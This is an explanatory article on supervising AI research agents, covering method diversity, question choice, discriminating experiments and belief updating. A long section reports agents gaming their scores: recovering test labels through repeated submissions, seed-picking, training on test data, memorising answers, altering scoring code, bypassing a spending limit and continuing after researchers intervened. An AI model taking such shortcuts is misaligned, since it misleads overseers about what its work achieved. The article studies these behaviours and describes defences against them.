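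The approaches of Wen and colleagues' directed agents remained varied, while those of Chen and colleagues' agents converged within 20 methods. The reason isn't clear, since the agents in both studies shared their findings. The tasks, Claude versions and background material all differed, and Chen and colleagues' unguided agents had a literature survey that may already have given them most of what human direction would add.

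There is also less evidence for loose directions. Wen and colleagues ran one team of each kind, and agents that read each other's results don't count as nine independent trials, so some of the gap could be luck. Neither study gave loose directions, specific ideas and no guidance to several teams on the same task, which would be the decisive experiment. Until someone runs it, loose directions look like a reasonable default because each takes only a sentence to write. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, or up to $1,200 each, and the ideas brought no measurable gain as starting points.

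A supervisor can also push agents toward new methods by rejecting familiar ones. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if a language model rated it surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, with benchmark scores at least as good as before. Unfamiliar methods still need the same independent tests as familiar ones, because in the Petri audits the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

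Telling agents what to investigate appears to be more useful than telling them how to work. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed sequence in which agents proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained in full and analysed the results. It did worse than no prescribed workflow. Agents whose ideas rested on an untested assumption had to rush into full training, while agents without the sequence would first run a small experiment to test the assumption. These observations come from development logs, not a full-scale comparison. Some structure can still work, since Chen and colleagues' agents made steady progress even though they had to write a paper and get their code approved before each training run. A sensible compromise is to fix what agents must record and submit, but let them choose the order of their experiments.

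### Questions that agents formulate themselves

Fujimura went further and left the research question to the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and followed a written procedure. The agent first wrote down the first three questions it produced and labelled them obvious. It then listed at least six recent technologies and considered what each one newly makes possible. For each, it looked for people outside computer science who could use this to make a judgment they couldn't make before. It then used these results to write at least twelve more questions.

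The agent then discarded or revised a question if the technology was not essential to it, if someone had already done the work, if the answer followed from the definitions, or if there was no public data to check the answer against. It also had to state which decision would change for each possible result. After short feasibility tests, it scored the questions, sent the top five to another model for a critique without showing the scores, revised the scores if necessary, and chose one question.

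The five runs produced 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage. But they repeatedly drew on the same material, even though no run had access to another's work. All five listed AlphaEarth, a set of satellite-derived data, and four based their chosen study on it or similar data. The last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands. In every run, the first obvious question was about heat. Fujimura attributes some of this overlap to the procedure, because few recent technologies come with both open outputs and public data to check them against.

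The supervisor's wording had a larger effect. In one of the 13 development runs, when the field was computer science, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which were constraints the instructions had placed on the run. In the next version, Fujimura removed the field, suggested societal problems that open data could help with, and told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits. This time, 14 of 15 questions concerned societal problems. Fujimura changed several things at once, so this isn't a clean experiment, but a supervisor should still check whether an agent's questions reflect incidental details of the instructions.

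The outside critique improved the studies. It never changed which question the agent chose, but it changed the comparison or the measurement in every run. The critic made 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted most of them. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and check its estimates against the same computer-classified map, so errors in the map would have gone unnoticed. It switched to farmers' declarations. A later reviewer found a similar weakness in the new plan, which used the same declarations both as the ground truth and to check that ground truth.

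Choosing worthwhile questions remained the weakest point. Two outside AI models reviewed each final paper twice. Their average ratings for the questions were 3.2 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they flagged the design as already giving away part of the main answer. Nobody has calibrated these ratings against human judgment. A supervisor can apply the same test with little effort by writing down the expected answer before the run and asking what the laboratory would do differently if that answer turned out wrong.

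### Checks before and during a run

Reading the log is a poor way to find these patterns. Each run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed biased or incorrect impressions, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Counting the agents' choices is more reliable, and much of it can be done before the expensive part of a run.

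Suppose the plant-disease laboratory wants an agent to pick four test sets from 20 public collections of leaf photographs. The supervisor removes the published scores and has the agent write 20 separate plans without running any experiments. Before each plan, the supervisor shuffles the list. If position doesn't matter, about 16 of the 80 picks should come from the first four places, with a standard deviation of about 3. Thirty would be a clear warning that the agent favours the top of the list. Another 20 plans with the scores visible would show whether the scores lead the agent to choose easy collections. The same method works for a list of metrics.

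Each plan should also give a reason for every choice and name the best alternative the agent rejected. The agent may come up with a reason after making the choice, but the supervisor can test for this by comparing the repeated plans. If the agent picks a collection "because it resembles field conditions" only when that collection is near the top of the list, the stated reason isn't driving the choice. The supervisor should then choose the test sets personally and include photographs from real farms.

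Once experiments begin, a second model can label each attempt by its method, using the code rather than the agent's description, while a person checks a sample of the labels. The supervisor can then plot the entropy of the labels for the last 20 or so attempts next to the best validation score. If both are flat and the entropy is low, it is time to start a new session on a neglected kind of method. The supervisor can also use prompts to schedule this exploration in advance. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 agent-run experiments, entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents converged on one model, then rose to 3.8 when diversity quotas in their prompts made them explore again.

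## Checking whether an experiment could tell rival explanations apart

A run can explore many kinds of method without establishing why the best one worked. In the wheat project, the 95% accuracy alone can't show whether the wider crop helped by revealing signs of disease, such as spots on the stem, or by revealing the blue tray. Repeating the training with new random seeds would give 95% again, but both explanations predict that result, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

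Recolouring the trays grey in the test photographs would be more useful. Accuracy should stay near 95% if the classifier relies on the stems and drop sharply if it relies on the tray. This is a discriminating experiment because its result depends on which explanation is true. A supervisor can check whether an experiment is discriminating before the agent uses any computing time, by asking what result each explanation predicts.

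### Measuring the disagreement

In 1965 Hunter and Reiner proposed choosing the experiment on which rival models' predictions differ most, according to Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, developed a procedure that recalculates the most discriminating next experiment after each result. Their criterion weights each pair of explanations by its probabilities and allows for noise. If the noise is the same under every explanation, it ranks experiments in the same order as a simpler measure:

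V(e) = Σ pᵢ pⱼ (mᵢ − mⱼ)², summed over every pair of explanations

Here pᵢ is the probability that explanation i is true, and mᵢ is the result it predicts for experiment e. If all the explanations predict the same result, V is zero.

Suppose explanations A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To score an experiment, multiply each pair's probabilities by the squared difference between their predictions, then add the results. For experiment 1, A, B and C predict 10, 10 and 12. A and B predict the same value, so that pair adds nothing, and the score is 0.5 × 0.2 × 2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64. For experiment 2, they predict 10, 12 and 11, so the score is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.76. Experiment 2 scores higher mainly because A and B, the two most probable explanations, predict different values.

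Expected information gain, which goes back to Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty:

EIG(e) = entropy of the probabilities now − average entropy after the result of e

This is the same Shannon entropy that measures variety among methods, applied to the probabilities of the explanations. In the example, it starts at 1.49 bits. With almost no noise, experiment 2 would identify the true explanation and provide all 1.49 bits, while experiment 1 would show only whether C is true.

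| Experiment | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | V | EIG with negligible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 0.76 | 1.49 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 1.44 | 0.72 bits |

V and EIG can disagree, as they do on Experiment 3. It has by far the highest V, but it can't separate A from B however precise the measurements are. Olofsson and colleagues describe this as a known criticism of Box and Hill's criterion, which can give high scores to experiments that split the explanations into distant groups without separating the members of each group. When noise is large compared with the gaps between predictions, V and EIG rank experiments almost identically.

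V is easier to calculate than EIG because it needs only one predicted number per explanation, rather than the full range of likely results. For a short list of explanations, a supervisor can calculate V and then check which pairs the highest-scoring experiment fails to separate. The probabilities assigned to the explanations are often guesses, but with only two explanations they don't affect the choice of experiment, because they multiply every experiment's score by the same factor (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968, *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*).

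### How noise can favour the wrong experiment

In machine learning, finding out what an explanation predicts often requires pilot runs. For example, to learn what results to expect if the labels are corrupted, an agent can corrupt some labels on purpose, train a model and examine the results.

Suppose the agent bases each prediction on four pilot runs with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a standard error of 0.5. If the estimate for C in experiment 1 is 12.5 instead of 12, V rises from 0.64 to 1.00 and experiment 1 ranks above experiment 2. An error of 0.2 would have been enough to change the ranking.

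Noise also raises the estimated V on average, because squaring turns errors in either direction into apparent disagreement. With the probabilities above and independent errors, it adds an average of 0.62 times the squared standard error. If the agent made only one pilot run per prediction, an experiment on which all three explanations agree would have an average estimated V of 0.62, almost as high as the true value for experiment 1. An agent that picks the experiment with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick a noisy one. This selection effect occurs during planning, before there are any results to report.

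### ProbeAudit

*ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) gives a way to check whether pilot runs justify the choice of experiment. First, the supervisor or the agent lists the candidate explanations and possible experiments, and declares the score (here V) and a tolerance, such as 10%.

The agent then does pilot runs for every combination of explanation and experiment, using the same random seeds for each. An easy split of the data tends to raise all the scores together, so the difference between two explanations' scores on the same seed is often less noisy than either score. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.45 times that of a single score, compared with 1.41 times if they were uncorrelated.

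Next, ProbeAudit calculates a confidence interval for each difference, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. From these it derives a lower and an upper bound on V for each experiment. The bounds hold for any probabilities of the explanations, so the agent can keep using them as its beliefs change. With a 10% tolerance, the verdict on a chosen experiment is:

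- **Supported** if its lower bound is above 90% of the highest upper bound among the alternatives.
- **Contradicted** if its upper bound is below 90% of the highest lower bound among the alternatives.
- **Unresolved** in all other cases.

For example, suppose V lies between 0.70 and 0.85 for the chosen experiment and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the only alternative. The choice is supported, because 0.70 is more than 90% of 0.75. If noisier pilots widened the alternative's range to 0.50–0.90, the choice would be unresolved.

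Guo first tested the method on 167,328 stored training runs. The explanations were six versions of a model, most of them with a planted defect such as corrupted labels or unscaled inputs. When Guo spread the pilot runs evenly, with an average of 32 seeds per combination, the method certified 38.1% of 1,920 decisions as within 10% of the best available V. When Guo concentrated the same number of runs on the leading experiment and its closest rival, it certified 48.1%. All the certified choices were within the 10% tolerance when Guo checked them against separate runs.

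The success rate ranged from 1 of 240 decisions in one collection of runs to 239 of 240 in another. But choices without a certificate were often good too. Across all the decisions made with concentrated runs, the experiment with the highest estimated V fell short of the true best by an average of only 0.91%.

A second test checked whether the audit could catch bad choices, using a policy that deliberately picked the experiment with the lowest estimated V. With 32 pilot seeds, the most sensitive version of the audit contradicted 10 of this policy's 960 choices. With 96 seeds, it contradicted 121 and left the other 839 unresolved. It also left unresolved every choice by the two policies that maximised V or EIG. A supervisor should therefore expect the verdict to usually be "unresolved" and not treat it as evidence of a good or bad choice.

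Much of this weakness comes from the number of comparisons. With six explanations and six experiments, 225 intervals must all hold at once. When Guo replayed the decisions without correcting for this, the share of clear verdicts rose from 10.4% to 50.2%, but those verdicts carry no overall guarantee. Three explanations and three experiments would require only nine intervals, so keeping both lists short makes the audit much more useful.

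Guo tested only scripted policies, with no language-model agent, and used small models with planted defects. A certificate also applies only to V, and an experiment with a high V can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. On one noisy dataset, choosing experiments by V identified the planted cause 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for EIG. The list of explanations matters even more, because if nobody in the wheat project had thought of the tray, ProbeAudit could have certified an experiment as the best one for separating two wrong explanations.

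### Whether agents revise their beliefs

An experiment that could tell rival explanations apart helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the logs with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and update. In 68% of these logs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of them.

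The 26% is a share of all the logs, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. The 68% also covers routine work such as setting up simulations. In tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, the figure was 60%, which is still high.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured the problem more directly by simulating gene networks whose faults they knew. Each network had 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Agents running seven different models experimented on the networks, named the fault and then tried to repair it. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A repair can work by compensating for the fault elsewhere, so a successful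 repair doesn't show that the agent understood the cause.

In 43 networks, at least one available experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation. The agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, barely more often than random selection would (19.2%). They ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models complete records of earlier sessions. When the records included the result that each of two candidate faults would produce in every experiment, the models picked the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Without these expected results, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find and use a decisive result, but they often failed to work out what results each fault would produce. They also tended to treat differences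 smaller than the noise as evidence.

Agents that pushed the faulty component both up and down diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for agents that pushed it in only one direction. The first group may have tested both directions because they already suspected the component, but the check takes little effort. In the wheat project, the agent could run this check by removing the tray from photographs of rusted leaves and adding it to photographs of healthy ones.

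In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), agents had more help and got better results. Each agent had five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms drove a simulated chemical reaction. After each experiment, a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data. All ten models updated their beliefs well, and the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) beat two standard methods of choosing experiments. No model did as well as a program that simulated each mechanism and chose experiments by approximate EIG. The fitting program probably explains much of the contrast with the gene networks, because it compared the explanations with the data for the agents.

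### Getting predictions in writing

These results suggest asking the agent for a table of predictions before each expensive experiment, with a row for every explanation, including a bug or a quirk in the data. The supervisor should also ask the agent to calculate the predictions with a simulation or pilot runs, and check that they differ by more than the noise, because writing plausible predictions doesn't necessarily help an agent find the right explanation. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to spell out their predictions and the reasoning behind each experiment, the written predictions improved on average for all nine, with no clear gain in how often they found the right mechanism. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke the rules of probability when updating their beliefs, but did far better when they could reason at length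 and run code.

Asking a model for counterexamples can also help. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), models guessed a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples to test. They mostly proposed examples that fitted their current guess. Two kinds of prompt that encouraged them to look at opposite cases raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering. Models that don't reason first gained much less from one prompt and did worse on average with the other.

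A supervisor can also have the agent record how its beliefs change. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent a register in which every hypothesis has a probability that only recorded evidence can change. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported if its probability is 0.8 or above and as refuted if it is 0.2 or below. In three runs without the register, an agent using the same model spent 83% of its classified research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, although it may have changed its beliefs without recording the changes.

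With the register, evidence moved some hypotheses from probable to improbable and others the opposite way. But every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have judged these well from the start, or its tests may have been too weak to refute them. To find out, the supervisor can take the explanation the agent rates most probable, ask which result would lower that probability below 0.2, and have the agent run an experiment that could produce that result.

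## Shortcuts agents use to raise their score

An agent can raise its score in ways that have nothing to do with the research question. The best-documented examples come from the April 2026 study of nine Claude copies, in which agents found four kinds of shortcut that none of the researchers had predicted.

### The task behind the headline score

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the study, the weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The strong model has to learn the task from labels that are often wrong, without copying the mistakes.

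In the main task, the student judged which of two chat replies people prefer. In two other tasks, it judged whether a math solution or a computer program was correct. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as the same strong model trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached 0.23. The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the fully supervised student 80, the researchers' student would score 64.6 and the agents' student 79.4.

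Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all the examples, and reached 0.68.

The agents never had the answers to the test questions, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The agents had been optimising this score for days, so the 0.97 is weaker evidence than a result on data they had never been scored on.

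### Four shortcuts and their remedies

Some agents exploited patterns in how researchers had built the data. On the mathematics task, according to Anthropic, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. On the programming task, the researchers had collected programs from several language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style, but this created a new pattern. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs.

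The written rules allowed these methods, but the gain should have come from the teacher's labels and the student's own knowledge. A supervisor can test whether it did by replacing the teacher's labels with random ones and the student with a much weaker model. If the score barely changes, the method depends on neither. The supervisor then needs new data, built differently, to find out whether anything useful remains.

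Agents also searched for lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models and started again. PGR is meant to compare methods, but part of this gain comes from luck on the particular test questions. A series of submissions that differ only in the seed is a sign of this shortcut. To counter it, the evaluator can choose the seeds, train each method several times and return the average score. Each training run in this study took up to two hours, so repeating every submission would be slow, but repeating only the best few is practical.

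Agents used their scores to work out some of the test labels, even after the labels were removed from their workspace. If an agent changes only one answer and the score rises, the new answer is correct. Agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. The submission history shows this as successive sets of predictions that differ by one answer.

Learning five answers barely changes the PGR. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the teacher scores 60% and the fully supervised student scores 80%. One answer then changes the PGR by 0.005. An agent would guess about half of the five correctly anyway, so learning them all adds only about 0.01. But an agent with unlimited submissions could continue through the rest of the test.

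People who run machine-learning competitions have the same problem. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2015 analyses of it. One, by Blum and Hardt, proposes a "ladder", in which the server reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.02, a single answer worth 0.005 would usually have no visible effect. The drawback is that the agent also can't see a genuine improvement of 0.01.

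A stronger defence is to have agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, as Chen and colleagues did in the later study of ten alignment failures. The agents then can't see the test questions or change one answer at a time. Whatever the agents submit, the supervisor should keep a second test set that the server never uses for scoring during the run.

On the programming task, agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs that the student was meant to judge. This bypasses both teacher and student, so a high score isn't evidence of learning from a weak supervisor, even though testing is a sensible way to find out whether a program works. Human overseers can't forbid running code, because agents need to run it to train models. Requiring a trained model isn't enough either, because an agent could test the training programs and teach the student the resulting labels. The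 remedy is to state explicitly where labels may come from and to check the code before scoring.

### Why two common safeguards missed them

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions worked against these shortcuts only when the limit was very tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still took the same shortcuts.

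This makes sense, because exploiting a pattern in the data or running the programs takes only one submission. Picking lucky seeds takes several, but the best of 10 noisy scores is already inflated about 60% as much as the best of 100. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* described a similar experience with Claude Fable, which had 20 submissions for an image-processing task. The agent was told that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set, but it spent its last 13 submissions on seed variations of one algorithm.

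Wen and colleagues had also included out-of-distribution test data, questions that differ systematically from the training data. The mathematics problems came from a different competition, and the programming problems came from the same collection but were harder. Methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these questions too.

The likely reason is that the problems changed but the method of producing candidate solutions did not. If the most common answer is usually right for one set of problems, it will often be right for another. The blue tray shortcut in the wheat project would also pass such a test if the laboratory photographed a new variety of wheat at the same research station. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data, so the supervisor should vary the collection and labelling methods as well as the subject and difficulty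 of the examples.

### What carried over to new settings

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets. They applied two of the leading ideas from the chat task to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods. The top-scoring idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where its score was still about double that of the best human-tuned method. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. This second idea relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

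Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels and retrains the student. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers attribute the small gain to a weak starting signal, since they had used only a simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

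Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' "most effective method", but the research post gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The top-scoring method therefore seems not to have been tested in production. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production", which is too strong a claim for one trial of one idea. The trial does show that a high PGR on two small models does not guarantee a gain elsewhere.

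Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used such shortcuts, so cheating probably doesn't explain the 0.97. Some of it may still reflect luck and close fitting to the chat test. The comparison with people also favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The transfer results are a better guide to what the agents discovered. They show that at least one idea works beyond the original data, though how well it works varies greatly between tasks.

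### How often agents take shortcuts

Wen and colleagues describe the shortcuts but don't count them. Other studies from 2026 report how often agents take them. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model on a chosen benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test data or submitting a different model. A language model checked each run, and any run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

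The check flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags, in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, while others copied them into "synthetic" examples or wrote training data to match the questions the model had failed. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted another company's finished model.

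Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, because Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6% to Opus 4.6's 23.2%, and had no flags. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

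Prasad and colleagues measured a much higher rate by planting optional shortcuts in small prediction tasks. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training and the public test data, like the photographs of the same leaf in the wheat project. An agent can look up each source's typical value instead of learning a general rule, but this fails on hidden data from new sources. Across seven models, judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking.

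That figure includes honest mistakes, because the judges also counted solutions that came to depend on the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. A careful analyst might use the source's identifier in good faith. More worryingly, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% in runs with an explicit warning against such leaks. Agents also often recognised the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in about a third of the runs where it used one, but submitted the solution anyway.

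*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on training a model and improving the software around it. Every submitted system passed three audits, which looked for overlap with test questions, checked where the model came from and reviewed the log. The researchers stopped and excluded another run because the agent had found a way around its spending limit. The audit results are encouraging, but the overlap check used text-matching, which can miss paraphrased test questions. The agents could also practise on the tasks used for their final scores, so even an honest run's score is not a held-out result.

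*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on the practical task of identifying, from an error-filled transcript, which verses of the Quran someone had recited. Both agents had the same instructions and an hour per run. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each of its three solutions, largely to memorise answers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, did this in none of its three runs.

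| Study | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | Test data in the training set | 12 flags in 84 runs for Claude Opus 4.6, none for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Prasad and colleagues | A final solution that relies on a planted shortcut, deliberately or not | 57.1% of runs, from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Chen and colleagues | Cheating in any attempt, successful or not | 2.4% of 1,601 methods |
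| Meng and colleagues | A submitted system that fails an audit | None, with one further run excluded |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | Memorised answers in the final program | 3 of 6 runs, then none of 6 after a redesign |

These rates are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted individual methods while most of the others counted whole runs. At 2.4%, a run of 150 methods would contain three or four cases of cheating on average. Kimi K2.5's low rate is also misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

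### The task's design or the model's tendencies

Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged for taking shortcuts in about 14% of its runs in one study, while another reported a rate of 76.1%. A fixed tendency to cheat can't explain such a difference, though some of it may arise because the studies counted different things. *To Train or To Game*, a newsletter discussion of PostTrainBench, attributes cheating to the set-up, in which cheating is often the easiest way to improve the score and is penalised only afterwards. Sometimes the set-up misleads agents unintentionally. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on one benchmark's test questions because the public download labels them "train".

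A benchmark's design can greatly affect how often agents cheat. When Prasad and colleagues removed four rules against specific kinds of cheating from PostTrainBench's instructions, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. Without the rules, one model reached 99.4% on a programming benchmark after two hours, while the best run with the rules reached 67.7% after ten. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found in *RewardHackingAgents* that agents tried to alter the scoring program in about half of their runs. Locking the program eliminated this but increased running time by 25–31%.

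In the Quran study, the instructions didn't forbid memorising answers, and the error report listed the correct verses whenever the program got one wrong. Askarbekuly and colleagues then held out some recordings for testing, removed the answers from the report, told both agents about the split and isolated each run from the others. After that, none of the solutions contained memorised answers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

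Yet the design was the same for both agents in the first round, and only Codex memorised answers. Prasad and colleagues also found large differences between models on the same tasks. When they reran two of the models with the same supporting software, the rates hardly changed, so the software probably doesn't explain the differences. METR (2026), which used software tasks rather than research tasks, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Rogero's plausible explanation is that training reinforces cheating whenever it succeeds.

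Instructions don't always stop such habits. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs. In one, a language model scored a blog post, and the agents kept resubmitting nearly the same text, hoping for a lucky score. The researchers intervened, but the agents continued to follow their original instruction to maximise the score. In another run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and then built harder tests for themselves. This run was the most successful of the three.

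The evidence fits the explanation that the task's design determines which shortcuts raise the score, while the model affects how often an agent takes them. A model's record on one task does not reliably predict its behavior on the next, since Claude models took shortcuts least often in the Quran study but were among the most frequent users of them in two others. Supervisors also have more control over the design than over the model, because they can lock the scoring program, withhold answers and reserve a final test whichever model they use.

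Fixing the design can also change which agent looks better. In the second round of the Quran study, Codex still pushed its score, where lower is better, much lower on the visible recordings than on new ones. But its solutions were more accurate than Claude's at finding and separating verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. One Codex solution mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which none of Claude's did. Three runs each are too few to rank the agents, but anyone who had dropped Codex after the first round would have missed the solutions that did best on the main task.

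## Results picked from many runs and many analyses

An agent that takes no shortcuts can still report an inflated result if it tries many methods and reports the best. In the wheat project, picking the best of 40 equally good variants produced a false gain of about 1.1 points. The same problem arises when an agent analyses one dataset in many ways and reports the clearest answer.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

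Suppose 150 methods are equally good, with a true score of 70, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores will average about 70, but the highest will be about 75.3. The expected inflation is:

inflation = c(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

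| Number of tries (n) | c(n) | Inflation if σ = 2 points | Inflation if σ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries, so cutting the tries from 150 to 10 lowers it only from 5.3 to 3.1 points. Halving the noise while keeping all 150 tries lowers it to 2.6 points. That takes about four times as many test questions, or four times as many training runs if the noise comes from random seeds.

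Rescoring the winner on fresh data removes the inflation. The winner came first because it was lucky with the original questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected score is 70 again. The new score still has a noise of 2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the supervisor chooses the winner before rescoring. Rescoring five equally good finalists and reporting the best score brings back 2.3 points of inflation.

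Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds does not replace testing on new questions. If the claim is about a method rather than one trained model, the supervisor needs both, because a lucky seed can produce a model that really is better than the method usually yields.

In practice some methods are better than others, and part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, the real share is, on average:

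real share = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores. With τ and σ both at 2 points, the best of 150 measured scores lies about 7.5 points above the average method, and half of that lead is real. With τ at 1 point, the lead is about 5.9 points and only a fifth of it is real. Picking the top scorer is therefore still a sensible way to choose a method, but its score in the contest is a poor estimate of how good it is.

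The table assumes independent noise. Variants that make nearly the same mistakes tend to be lucky on the same questions, so 150 near-copies produce less inflation than 150 unrelated methods.

### Selection on test scores

A separate test set protects against this inflation only if the test scores are not used to choose the winner. The selection steps in The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory have access to these scores, and Luo and colleagues tested whether this access changes the choice. For each system, they took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects. Each set of five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

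Luo and colleagues then made a second version of each set, keeping the training and validation scores but reversing the test scores, so that the candidate that was best on training and validation data had the worst test score and vice versa. They had each system's own selection step choose from both versions ten times per project, for 200 trials per version.

| Candidate chosen, by rank on training and validation scores | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
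|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Only the test scores differed between the two versions, so they must have caused the shift in what the selection step chose. If it had used only training and validation scores, its choices would have been about the same in both. The use of test scores in selection is hard to detect in ordinary use because a method that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too.

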